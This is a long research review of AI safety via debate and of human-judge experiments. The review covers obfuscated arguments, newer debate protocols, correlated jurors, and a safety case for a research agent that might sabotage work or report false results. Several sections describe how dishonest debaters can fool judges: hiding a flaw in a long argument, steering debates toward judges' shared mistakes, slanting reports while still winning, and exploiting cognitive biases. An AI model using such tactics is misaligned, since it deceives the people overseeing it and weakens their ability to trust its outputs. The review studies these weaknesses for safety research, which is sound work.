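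The judge also has to be reliable on the small questions at the end of the debate. This doesn't always require understanding the subject. In a dispute over a long proof, for example, the last question may be whether one line follows from three others, which a careful reader can sometimes check without knowing all the terms. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge firmly believes, Bob's rebuttal may fail even if it is correct, and training will then reward Alice for the falsehood.

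Finally, a false answer must contain a flaw that a debater can find and show to the judge. The prime-counting game guarantees this, because if the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. In an ordinary argument, however, several pieces of weak evidence may all be accurate and still not justify the conclusion. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence, but say this needs testing. Some false arguments are obfuscated, meaning that neither the judge nor an honest debater can find the faulty step in practice. Researchers have designed newer protocols to deal with these arguments.

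Even if all of this holds, it guarantees only a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win in several ways and may choose one that also serves another purpose. Bob, for instance, could pick whichever true rebuttal makes an observatory he favors look best. This resembles paltering, except that the judge still reaches the right verdict. In their mathematical model, a debater can slant its reports slightly without reducing its chances of winning, and the information this conveys about an unrelated matter adds up over many rounds. They propose checking for slants that persist from round to round, which limits such slanting but gives the judge more work.

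## Hidden flaws and judges' mistakes as limits on the theory

Bob won the telescope debate because he knew about the 2004 picture. The theory assumes that an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false answer, and that the judge rules correctly once someone points it out. Debates between people cast doubt on the first assumption in 2020, and theorists have since designed protocols that try to work without it. They have made less progress on handling judges who get the last, small question wrong.

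### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found ways to block several dishonest tactics, such as using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning only after hearing the reply. They had no fix for the obfuscated argument, in which the dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. The argument must contain an error, but neither the judge nor the honest debater can find it.

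Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 100 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but each step looks 99% likely to be right and he cannot tell which one to dispute. If he picks one at random and the judge checks it, they find the error 1% of the time. Otherwise Bob can only insist that there is an error somewhere.

A dishonest Bob could say the same about a sound argument. A randomly chosen step always passes the check if the argument is sound, and passes 99% of the time if the argument contains one error. The total variation distance D between the two cases is therefore 0.01, so one check allows at most 50.5% accuracy on an even mix of sound and flawed arguments. After 20 different steps have passed, the chance that the argument is sound has risen only from 50% to about 56%.

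A patient judge could check all 100 steps, but not a million, and checking a single step may require its own debate. An argument is easier to test if its conclusion holds despite a few errors. If the conclusion fails only when at least ten of the 100 steps are wrong, 20 random checks will expose a false conclusion about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments short enough to check or robust in this way. They believed that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument.

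They illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Alice claims that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above it. At least one of these two claims is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where a factor lies. If he could tell for any X, he could factor the number.

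Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, since Bob could explain that finding factors is notoriously hard. They saw no such warning sign in their physics debates, which included problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The honest arguments were also long, and one wrong step could ruin them. An experienced physicist may sense that an approach is suspicious without being able to prove it to a judge, because that sense comes from having solved many similar problems.

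This evidence is limited because the team built the arguments for a small set of questions and did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws. The problem can also arise in iterated amplification, where someone may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and the resulting tree of subquestions can look just like a good one.

Obfuscated arguments also weaken the complexity results. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater is limited to polynomial time, debate can be trusted only for questions in MA. This is a class similar to NP, in which a checker that can make random choices reads a single written proof. Debate would then lose most of its theoretical advantage over a single adviser.

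### Protocols for debaters with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023 for tasks that can be written as a computation in which most steps are mechanical and some require human judgment. One debater lays out the steps and the other disputes one of them. The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar who does exponentially more. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, protocols of this kind need only a few human judgments to catch a wrong claim.

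In the 100-step example, Bob would win by working through every step himself and finding where Alice's result differs from his. To do this, he must be able to go through the whole argument in a form that people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why he may not be able to. A model may reach its answer by a short route that people cannot follow, while the version they can follow is far longer. If the short route takes a million steps and the longer version takes the square of that number, Bob must work through a trillion steps.

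Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the critic an easier job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to say which is false. Alice must then show that one of his estimates is too high or too low. The debate continues on the disputed claim, which Alice may break down again.

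Suppose Bob gives each of Alice's 100 steps a 99% chance of being right. His estimates imply one error on average, which fits his view that the conclusion is false. Alice does not know where the error is either, so she cannot show that he is wrong about any particular step, and the hidden flaw no longer helps her.

But this also makes it harder to defend a true conclusion. If all 100 steps are right, Bob can still give each one 99%. Each estimate is then only one percentage point too low, which a few checks cannot reveal. The protocol therefore guarantees an honest Alice a win only if her argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the main one. Under that condition, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the opponent.

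The 100-step argument is unstable because Bob can claim a 50% chance of at least one error while doubting each step by only half a percentage point. If a conclusion instead rests on 100 pieces of evidence and fails only when at least 50 are wrong, Bob must expect at least 25 wrong pieces (0.5 × 50) to claim a 50% chance of failure. He must therefore doubt the pieces by at least 25 percentage points on average. If all the pieces are sound, Alice can easily find one whose probability he has badly underestimated.

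A liar can thus no longer win with an obfuscated argument, but some true claims cannot win either. This tradeoff is probably good for training, unless the true claims that lose are mostly of one kind.

One way to make an argument stable is to support each smaller claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. However, Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge cannot confirm that the pieces are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed note by an independent student, analyzes the case where the pieces share a hidden flaw. Each piece is wrong no more often than an independent one would be, so inspecting them one at a time does not reveal the flaw. But they all go wrong together, so adding more does not make the vote safer.

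### How much the judge has to read

Even if Bob can find the flaw, the judge must spend time checking it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly. The number can be small because the judge reads only the step Bob disputes.

The same method can shorten the judge's work. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to reach a verdict on the transcript, and Bob disputes one step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to prove their logarithmic limit on how much the judge reads.

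They also prove that no protocol can do much better. If a question depends on a million bits of input, any of which could change the answer, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

The paper also gives about 20 bits as enough for the judge to read when the input is a million bits long, but that is close to the best case. The proven upper limit depends on how many steps the judge's procedure takes. For a procedure with a trillion steps, the limit is 43 bits, which is still very little to read.

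These figures count bits, not human judgments. The judge uses most of the bits only to find where to look, then makes a single small ruling. More importantly, the debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which step to dispute. The result therefore does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether it holds when the debaters' computing power is limited, or when nobody can write out the judge's reasoning step by step, as with a language model. The same difficulty arises with human judges.

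### Judges whose mistakes a debater can predict

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that doubly-efficient debate and similar protocols define what is correct by the human's judgments. If the person makes a mistake, the mistake counts as correct under the theory, and so does the play of a debater who exploits it to win.

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking" that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

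Systematic errors are worse than random ones because a liar can look for them. Suppose a judge always gets the same 1% of possible questions wrong, and Alice can choose among 300 lines of argument, each ending in a different question. If the questions the judge gets wrong are scattered at random, the chance that at least one line leads to one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Bob also influences where the debate goes, so Alice may not get there. Still, 99% accuracy on a random sample of questions is weak evidence of how the judge will do when an opponent picks the question. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and his co-authors consider the worst case crucial, meaning the claims that an adversary could steer the debate towards.

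A jury can help if its members make different mistakes. Taking the majority vote of three independent judges cuts a 1% error rate to about 0.03%, as it does for the leaves of a decomposition. The chance that at least one of Alice's 300 lines leads to a question the majority gets wrong then falls from 95% to about 9%.

This benefit depends on independence. Suppose each juror, judging alone, is wrong on 20% of questions. The error rate of a majority vote is then:

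| Jurors | Independent errors | Half of each juror's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the column with half the errors shared, all the jurors are wrong together on 10% of questions and make independent mistakes on the rest. Adding jurors removes almost all of the independent mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the error rate never falls below 10%. If Alice steers every debate towards the questions that all the jurors get wrong, the jury will be wrong every time, however many jurors there are.

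The note on correlated evidence has a useful formula for this. If the errors of any two voters have correlation ρ, then *n* votes are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, judged by how much the share of wrong votes varies. This never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice, a jury of any size is worth at most 100 independent voters. In the half-shared column the correlation is about 0.44, so even a huge jury is worth little more than two.

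A larger jury can also be less accurate. If each juror independently has a 60% chance of getting a question wrong, a majority of 11 jurors will be wrong about 75% of the time.

Diversity therefore helps only if it makes jurors less likely to share the errors that matter. A doctor, a lawyer and an engineer may all have the same misconception about statistics. Carro and colleagues list several questions about jury design that Voudouris and colleagues leave open, including how to weigh jurors' confidence, whether jurors should confer, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury.

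### Checks that people sometimes carry out wrongly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead assumes that the judge makes mistakes and calculates how many checks make up for them. One person reviews one model's claim, with no opponent. In the paper's running example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, then picks requirements at random and checks them against the original records.

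Two numbers describe each round:

- The false-pass bound, *q*, is the highest chance that a correctly executed check passes a false claim. With 100 requirements, at least one of them broken, *q* is 99%.
- The execution bound, *c*, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A check is sure to expose a false claim only if the person does it correctly and it hits the fault. A false claim therefore survives a round with probability at most

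1 − c(1 − q).

The organiser rejects the schedule as soon as one check fails, and accepts it once enough checks have passed that the product of these survival probabilities is below a chosen limit, say 5%. The chance of accepting a false schedule is then at most 5%, whatever answers the model gives and even if the rounds are not independent.

Finding one broken requirement among 100 is as hard as finding the wrong step in Alice's argument. An organiser who never makes mistakes would need 299 random draws to reach the 5% limit, about three times the work of checking the whole list once, because the same requirement can be drawn more than once. If the organiser does each check correctly 99% of the time, the number rises only to 302. But to accept a true schedule, the organiser has to get all 302 checks right. Even with a perfectly reliable model, the theory can guarantee that this happens only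 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰²).

Splitting up the work is more useful when each small check has a good chance of finding the fault. The paper gives the example of checking the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). The reviewer can multiply the matrices directly or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which detects a wrong product at least half of the time. With the same total effort, the guaranteed limits are:

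| Method | Chance of accepting a wrong product | Chance of accepting a right product |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | at most 6.2% | at least 93.8% |
| Five Freivalds checks | at most 3.3% | at least 91.1% |

If the targets are at most 5% and at least 90%, only the five short checks meet both. But the figures come from assumptions about how much mental effort each task takes, not from tests with people. If the full multiplication takes half the assumed effort, it also meets both targets.

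Predictable mistakes also undermine this approach, because *c* has to hold for every check the person might face, including ones the model has worded to confuse them. Someone who is right 99% of the time may still be wrong nearly every time on one type of question. For that type, *c* is close to zero, so passing the check provides almost no evidence. An experimenter can measure a person's average accuracy but cannot easily test every wording a model might use.

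### Questions on which experts disagree

Whether the schedule has a conflict is a question with a definite answer, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of research consists of "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test for a good answer and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what an experiment's results imply is fuzzy in this sense, but writing the code for it is not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those on which human judgment is also systematically wrong.

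Most physicists in the 19th century believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether. A jury of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed, and they would all have been wrong. Physicists abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Later tests often correct such errors in science, but a judge in a debate has to rule before anyone has done those tests.

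Splitting a question into parts may not remove the disagreement. For example, the choice between two transit designs depends partly on how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth. If 60% of experts favor one answer to such a question, about a quarter of randomly chosen 11-member juries will reach the opposite verdict. It is unclear what calling such a jury 99% reliable would mean, because there is no gold label to compare its verdicts with.

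Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that do research on AI safety. They expect reviewers to miss more errors in this work than in human research, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Models also make mistakes that people rarely make. For example, a model testing another system for hidden goals might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to that system. Reviewers may not think to look for this, and human jurors from very different backgrounds could all miss it. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch.

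### What a debate safety case would require of judges

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one that Buhl, Pfau and colleagues sketched in 2025 is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The safety case rests on four claims:

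1. The agent has become good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. The agent does not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The second claim depends most on the judges, because an agent can be good at debate without being honest if the judges believe its lies. The fourth claim allows for some errors, so the judges do not have to be perfect, but it matters how the errors are distributed. Suppose the agent reports 1,000 results and ten are false. If the ten come from unrelated experiments, they may do little damage, and later work may expose them. If all ten concern the safety of the company's next system, because the judges share a misconception about it, they will seem to confirm one another.

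The third claim adds to the judges' work because, in the sketch, training continues while the agent is in use. People have to keep judging debates as the agent's research moves on to new subjects, and they may not be reliable on those subjects even if they were on earlier ones.

*Can we trust the judge?*, a proposal to use cognitive science in tests of debate, describes a safeguard that Buhl and colleagues suggest. Developers keep Alice fixed and train Bob against her, so that he learns to find flaws in her answers that a human judge might miss. This should leave fewer flaws hidden, but it does not make the judge more reliable. Bob still wins by persuading the judge, so he may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes to win against true answers.

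A company relying on this safety case would therefore need to know more than its judges' average accuracy. It would have to test the judges against debaters trained to fool them, on the subjects where a false result would do the most harm, and check whether the same arguments fool different judges.

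## Experiments in which people judge debates

In theory, a judge rules correctly once the debaters have narrowed their dispute to a small enough question. Since 2022, researchers have been testing how well people judge debates when they read a few hundred words of argument about an unfamiliar subject and pick a side. In some trials the arguments made no difference to judges' accuracy, while in one the judges did almost as well as people who had read the source themselves.

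### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The earliest trials used QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Bowman's and Wen's participants also answered. These questions suit debate experiments because researchers can hide the story from the judge.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the full text chose between the answers no more accurately with the arguments than without them. Because neither side could reply to the other, as they could in a fuller debate, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were still about as accurate without any arguments.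 The one-turn debates in Recchia's preliminary experiment did not clearly raise accuracy either.

Michael and colleagues got a much better result in 2023 with longer debates. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The questions were about science fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop. Judges could rarely guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

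Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the best achievable score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. The gap between debate and consultancy is larger for false acceptances alone. Every mistake in a debate over two answers means accepting the false one, so the false acceptance rate for debate was 16%. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time.

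The researchers examined what caused the wrong verdicts, about 25 in each group. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In the debates that did, the most common problem was that the honest debater hadn't used an important piece of evidence (46%). The judge overlooked a clear argument in 38% of these debates, and in 25% stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. The same lack of time to answer lies may be one reason Parrish's very short debates didn't help.

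The same study also tested GPT-4 as a debater and consultant, with human judges. Debate had no advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 used fewer quotations than people did, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was text it had already quoted. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, but in only 74% of those in which it argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be sure a consultant was lying once they caught a lie, but always had some doubt about an honest one.

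Judges were more accurate when the debaters were skilled people rather than GPT-4 (84% compared with 78%), but less accurate in consultancies when the single adviser was a skilled person rather than GPT-4 (74% compared with 80%). Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that as models become more capable, debate will work better and relying on a single adviser will work worse. This is weak evidence, because neither difference was statistically significant and people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill. The researchers also did not fully control how sessions were assigned to debate or consultancy. They started the debates in February 2023 and did not develop the consultancy baseline until June.

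The study's scoring rule gives −1 to a judge who reports 50% and stops immediately. On average, judges beat that score only in the human debates, where they averaged −0.89. Their averages in the other three set-ups were between −1.16 and −1.24, because they lost more points through confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds than they gained.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate between models could help people too. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total, and the software marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers trained 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.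 The judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In earlier research, people who could read the story without a time limit scored 89% on hard QuALITY questions, and Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do at least that well on the questions they selected.

Consultancy accuracy was almost the same as with Michael's GPT-4 (78% and 80%), but debate accuracy was ten points higher. The newer debaters were stronger, and choosing the best of 16 attempts probably improved their arguments further. Each debate also ran for a fixed three rounds, so judges couldn't stop too early, and the judges had passed a selection test. Comparing the two studies can't show which of these changes mattered most.

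Khan and colleagues tested the effect of persuasiveness more directly, though with models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The debaters' ability to argue for correct answers improved more than their ability to argue for wrong ones. This supports Irving's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when a debater can refute it with a quotation.

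### What the quotations contribute

Judges who have not read the story start with almost no evidence, so a genuine quotation from it can help them even if the argument around it is poor. In Khan's trial, a single consultant raised accuracy from 60% to 78% despite arguing for the wrong answer half of the time. Adding an opponent raised it to 88%. By this rough accounting, 18 of the 28 percentage points gained came from hearing someone who had read the story, and the other 10 came from hearing both sides.

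Judges in Michael's study saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, so the amount of quoted text does not explain why they did ten points worse in consultancies. Human consultants quoted an average of 402 characters per round, while two human debaters together quoted 362. Consultancies also ran longer, so by the end the judge had seen 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% in a debate.

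The important factor seems to be who chooses the quotations. Suppose a captain in a story promises early on to come back for his crew, but later sells his ship. A consultant who claims the captain meant to return can quote the promise and leave out the sale. An honest opponent would quote the sale. The judge then only has to compare two short passages, and doesn't need to know in advance that the second one exists or think to ask for it.

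Information asymmetry helps debate in these trials because the debaters have useful facts that the judge lacks, and because the software checks whether quotations are genuine, so the debaters cannot argue about that. Some real tasks are similar, such as checking a model's summary of thousands of documents, but checking a mathematical proof is not.

Debate should also be compared with simply asking the model. When Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the whole story, it scored 92.5% on similar questions, compared with 88% for people judging debates. Someone who could trust the model to answer honestly would probably have done better without the debate. Debate is more useful when the model might be arguing for a falsehood and nobody else can read the source.

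### Contested claims about COVID-19

Michael's judges began with no opinion about the obscure stories they were asked about, but people often have firm views on public health that may be hard to change. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims about the disease were true, and the researchers scored their answers against labels based on journal articles. Someone who strongly believes in masks, for example, might wrongly reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks.

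The debaters were two copies of GPT-4o, which argued for three rounds while the judge asked questions. No story was hidden from the judges, but the debaters could cite reference sources, so they still had somewhat more information than the judges. Judges gave a verdict before and after each session. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before to 70.1% after in the 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 consultancies. The ten-point difference between the final scores was statistically significant.

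Most of this difference came from judges with mainstream views, who scored 71.1% after debate and 56.0% after consultancy. Sceptical judges improved with both, to 69.0% after debate and 64.3% after consultancy, and the difference between those scores could be due to chance. Debate helped both groups, but the evidence that it works better than consultancy is strong only for judges with mainstream views.

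Consultancy barely changed average accuracy, but it changed many individual verdicts. The study reports how judges did when the consultant argued for the true answer and when it argued for the false one, which gives these shares of wrong verdicts:

| Sessions | Wrong before | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the true answer (218) | 38% | 16% |
| Consultant argued for the false answer (230) | 39% | 63% |
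| Debate (448) | 37% | 30% |

Consultants who argued for the true answer moved judges 22 points towards the truth, and those who argued for the false answer moved them 24 points away from it, so these effects cancelled out in the average. Judges gave fewer than half as many wrong verdicts after a debate as after hearing a consultant argue for the false answer, but almost twice as many as after hearing one argue for the true answer.

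Whether debate beats a single adviser therefore depends on how often the adviser is right, which was half of the time in the baseline. If judges reacted as they did in this trial, an adviser who argued for the true answer about 70% of the time would leave them as accurate as a debate did, and a more reliable adviser would leave them more accurate. For Michael's human debaters, a similar estimate puts the break-even point at about 86%. Judges who knew that their adviser was usually right would probably trust it more, which would change these figures.

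Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence a judge reports and the outcome (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate, so debate was only slightly better than always reporting 50%.

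Model judges did at least as well on the debates. GPT-4o scored 69.8% with no assigned role, and models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs scored 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so the human results cover only claims about COVID-19.

### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues removed the source text altogether in a series of experiments with 507 participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and synthetic embryo models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant read one debate and could not look anything up.

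One question was about US policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The statement marked true was that the government had banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The one marked false was that it had funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. The first debater pointed out that Concorde went into service in 1976. The second replied that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly at supersonic speed commercially, and said, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A participant who had never heard of Concorde had no quotation to check and had to decide which debater to believe.

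The example also shows a weakness in the gold labels. The "false" statement is partly true, because the US government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, using sources such as NASA, but no experts in these fields checked them.

Among 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. Among 80 who talked to a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not statistically significant, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

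The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks, because the group started below chance. Guessing would have raised its accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. Still, the debates gave these judges some useful information. Of the 23 who switched answers, 19 moved to the correct one. Random switching would have produced only 13 or 14 such moves, because 54 of the 92 judges had started out wrong.

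The final score is also close to chance. With 92 judges, 57.6% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. Two other groups provide more data, since they judged the same kind of debate alone before going on to discuss it:

| Group | Judges | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Later talked with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
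| Later talked with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The combined score of 58.6% has an interval of about 53% to 64%, so it is unlikely to be luck. The first group's low starting score was probably partly luck, because the other two groups started near 50%. These debates probably raised accuracy by about ten points, but still left about four in ten people with the wrong answer.

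It is less certain that debate did better than consultancy. Carro and colleagues' main result compares each group with its own starting point, and one group's change can be significant and the other's not even if the two methods work equally well. The debate group's final score was 8.9 points higher, with an interval of about −6 to +24, so the difference could be zero. The debate group also gained 18.8 points more, with an interval of about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple tests, but it started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The groups' beliefs before the session also differed, with 60% of the consultancy group holding the correct general view of their topic (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist), compared with 51% of the debate group.

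Participants would have done much better by asking Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model than the debaters, which answered about 85% of these questions correctly before seeing any debate. As with Khan's stories, debate would be worth using here only if people had reason to distrust the model's direct answer.

### Votes and discussion among judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one, as the theory of juries suggests. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, the human score rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest human score in the study.

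The researchers simulated the votes by sorting 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate and calculating what each group would have decided. A simple majority was right in 45 groups and the weighted vote in 47, so the apparent benefit of weighting is a difference of two groups. The simple majority's accuracy of 62.5% is about what one would expect, since a majority of three independent judges who are each right 59% of the time is right about 63% of the time.

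Voting did not overcome shared misconceptions. In half of the groups, most members started with the wrong general view of the topic. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only 44% of these groups, compared with 86% of the others. Debate still helped these groups, which had started at 19%.

Discussing a debate made people more confident but not measurably more accurate. After they talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, average confidence rose from 66 to 71, while accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence after a debate still helped somewhat in identifying reliable verdicts. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts in that analysis, but they made up only 28% of the total.

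### Model judges of the same debates

The title of Carro's paper claims that people correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. The comparison is uneven because five of the larger models already scored between 85% and 93% before the debate, which left them little room to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score from 85% to 90%, a significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and the other three models' scores did not change significantly.

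The three small open models had more room to improve, but all got worse, and the accuracy of one, Gemma-3-4B, fell significantly from 72% to 48%. Much of the drop was due to the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 68% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no significant order effect in the version of the test that compared them.

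In other runs, the researchers instructed models to start from a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 4% of the time before the debate and 20% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. It's hard to tell how much the debate persuaded the models, since a model that keeps its false belief may only be following its instructions.

In three-judge panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, they gave up a correct answer less often (19%) than a wrong one (26%). This contrast was clearer with seven judges, but going from three judges to seven did not reliably improve the final accuracy of either kind of panel. That result fits the calculation that extra judges add little if they make the same mistakes.

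### The effect of presentation

Judges may also respond to how a debater presents a case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Brown University, October 2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues asked 369 people to judge one debate each about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, one side presented its case in a way designed to appeal to known biases. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether it was right or wrong.

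The researchers set out to produce this effect, so its size does not show how often it occurs in ordinary debates. But debaters trained to win may learn any style that wins verdicts, and this result gives no reason to think that the honest side would benefit more from such a style.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side telling the truth spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference. The study used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each one, so the truthful side may have had an easier case in the two stories where it went first.

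### The trials side by side

The table gives final accuracy, with accuracy before the session in brackets where the researchers measured it. Because the questions differ in difficulty, comparing each result with the baseline in its row is more informative than ranking the rows.

| Trial | Task | Who debated | What the judge could see | Judges or sessions | Debate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
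| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Reading questions | People | One argument per side, not the full text | – | No gain | No arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Reading questions | People | Arguments and counter-arguments | – | No gain | No arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Reading questions | People | Debate and quotations, story hidden | 154 debates, 96 consultancies | 84% | Consultancy 74% |
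| Michael and colleagues | Reading questions | GPT-4 | Debate and quotations, story hidden | 87 debates, 76 consultancies | 78% | Consultancy 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Reading questions | GPT-4-Turbo | Debate and quotations, story hidden | 21 judges | 88% | Consultancy 78%, no help 60% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Law, medicine, Lojban | A model, one turn | Two arguments and a chatbot | 192 judges | 73% | Chatbot only 69% |
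| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | GPT-4o | Debate with cited sources | 68 judges, 448 sessions of each kind | 70% (63%) | Consultancy 60% (61%) |
| Carro and colleagues, single judges | Unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate only | 92 debates, 80 consultancies | 58% (41%) | Consultancy 49% (51%) |
| Carro and colleagues, weighted vote | Unfamiliar science | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate only | 72 groups of three | 65% (46%) | None |
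| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Language models | Debate, story hidden | 369 judges | 63% or 41%, by speaking order | None |

The highest scores come from trials in which skilled debaters argued over several rounds and could quote from a text the judge had not seen. In the trials without a hidden text, judges scored between 58% and 73%. Carro and colleagues point to a similar contrast in a 2024 study by Zachary Kenton and others, in which the judges were models.

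Hiding the text from the judge is not enough to make debate help, however. Parrish's debaters had too few turns, and GPT-4, when it debated in Michael's experiment, often failed to find useful new quotations. In Liu's detective stories, the facts could be interpreted in different ways, so knowing them did not settle who was guilty. Debate seems to help most when a short piece of evidence decides the question, one debater can find it, and the judge can recognise it. All the evidence that debate works better than an adviser comes from trials in which the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

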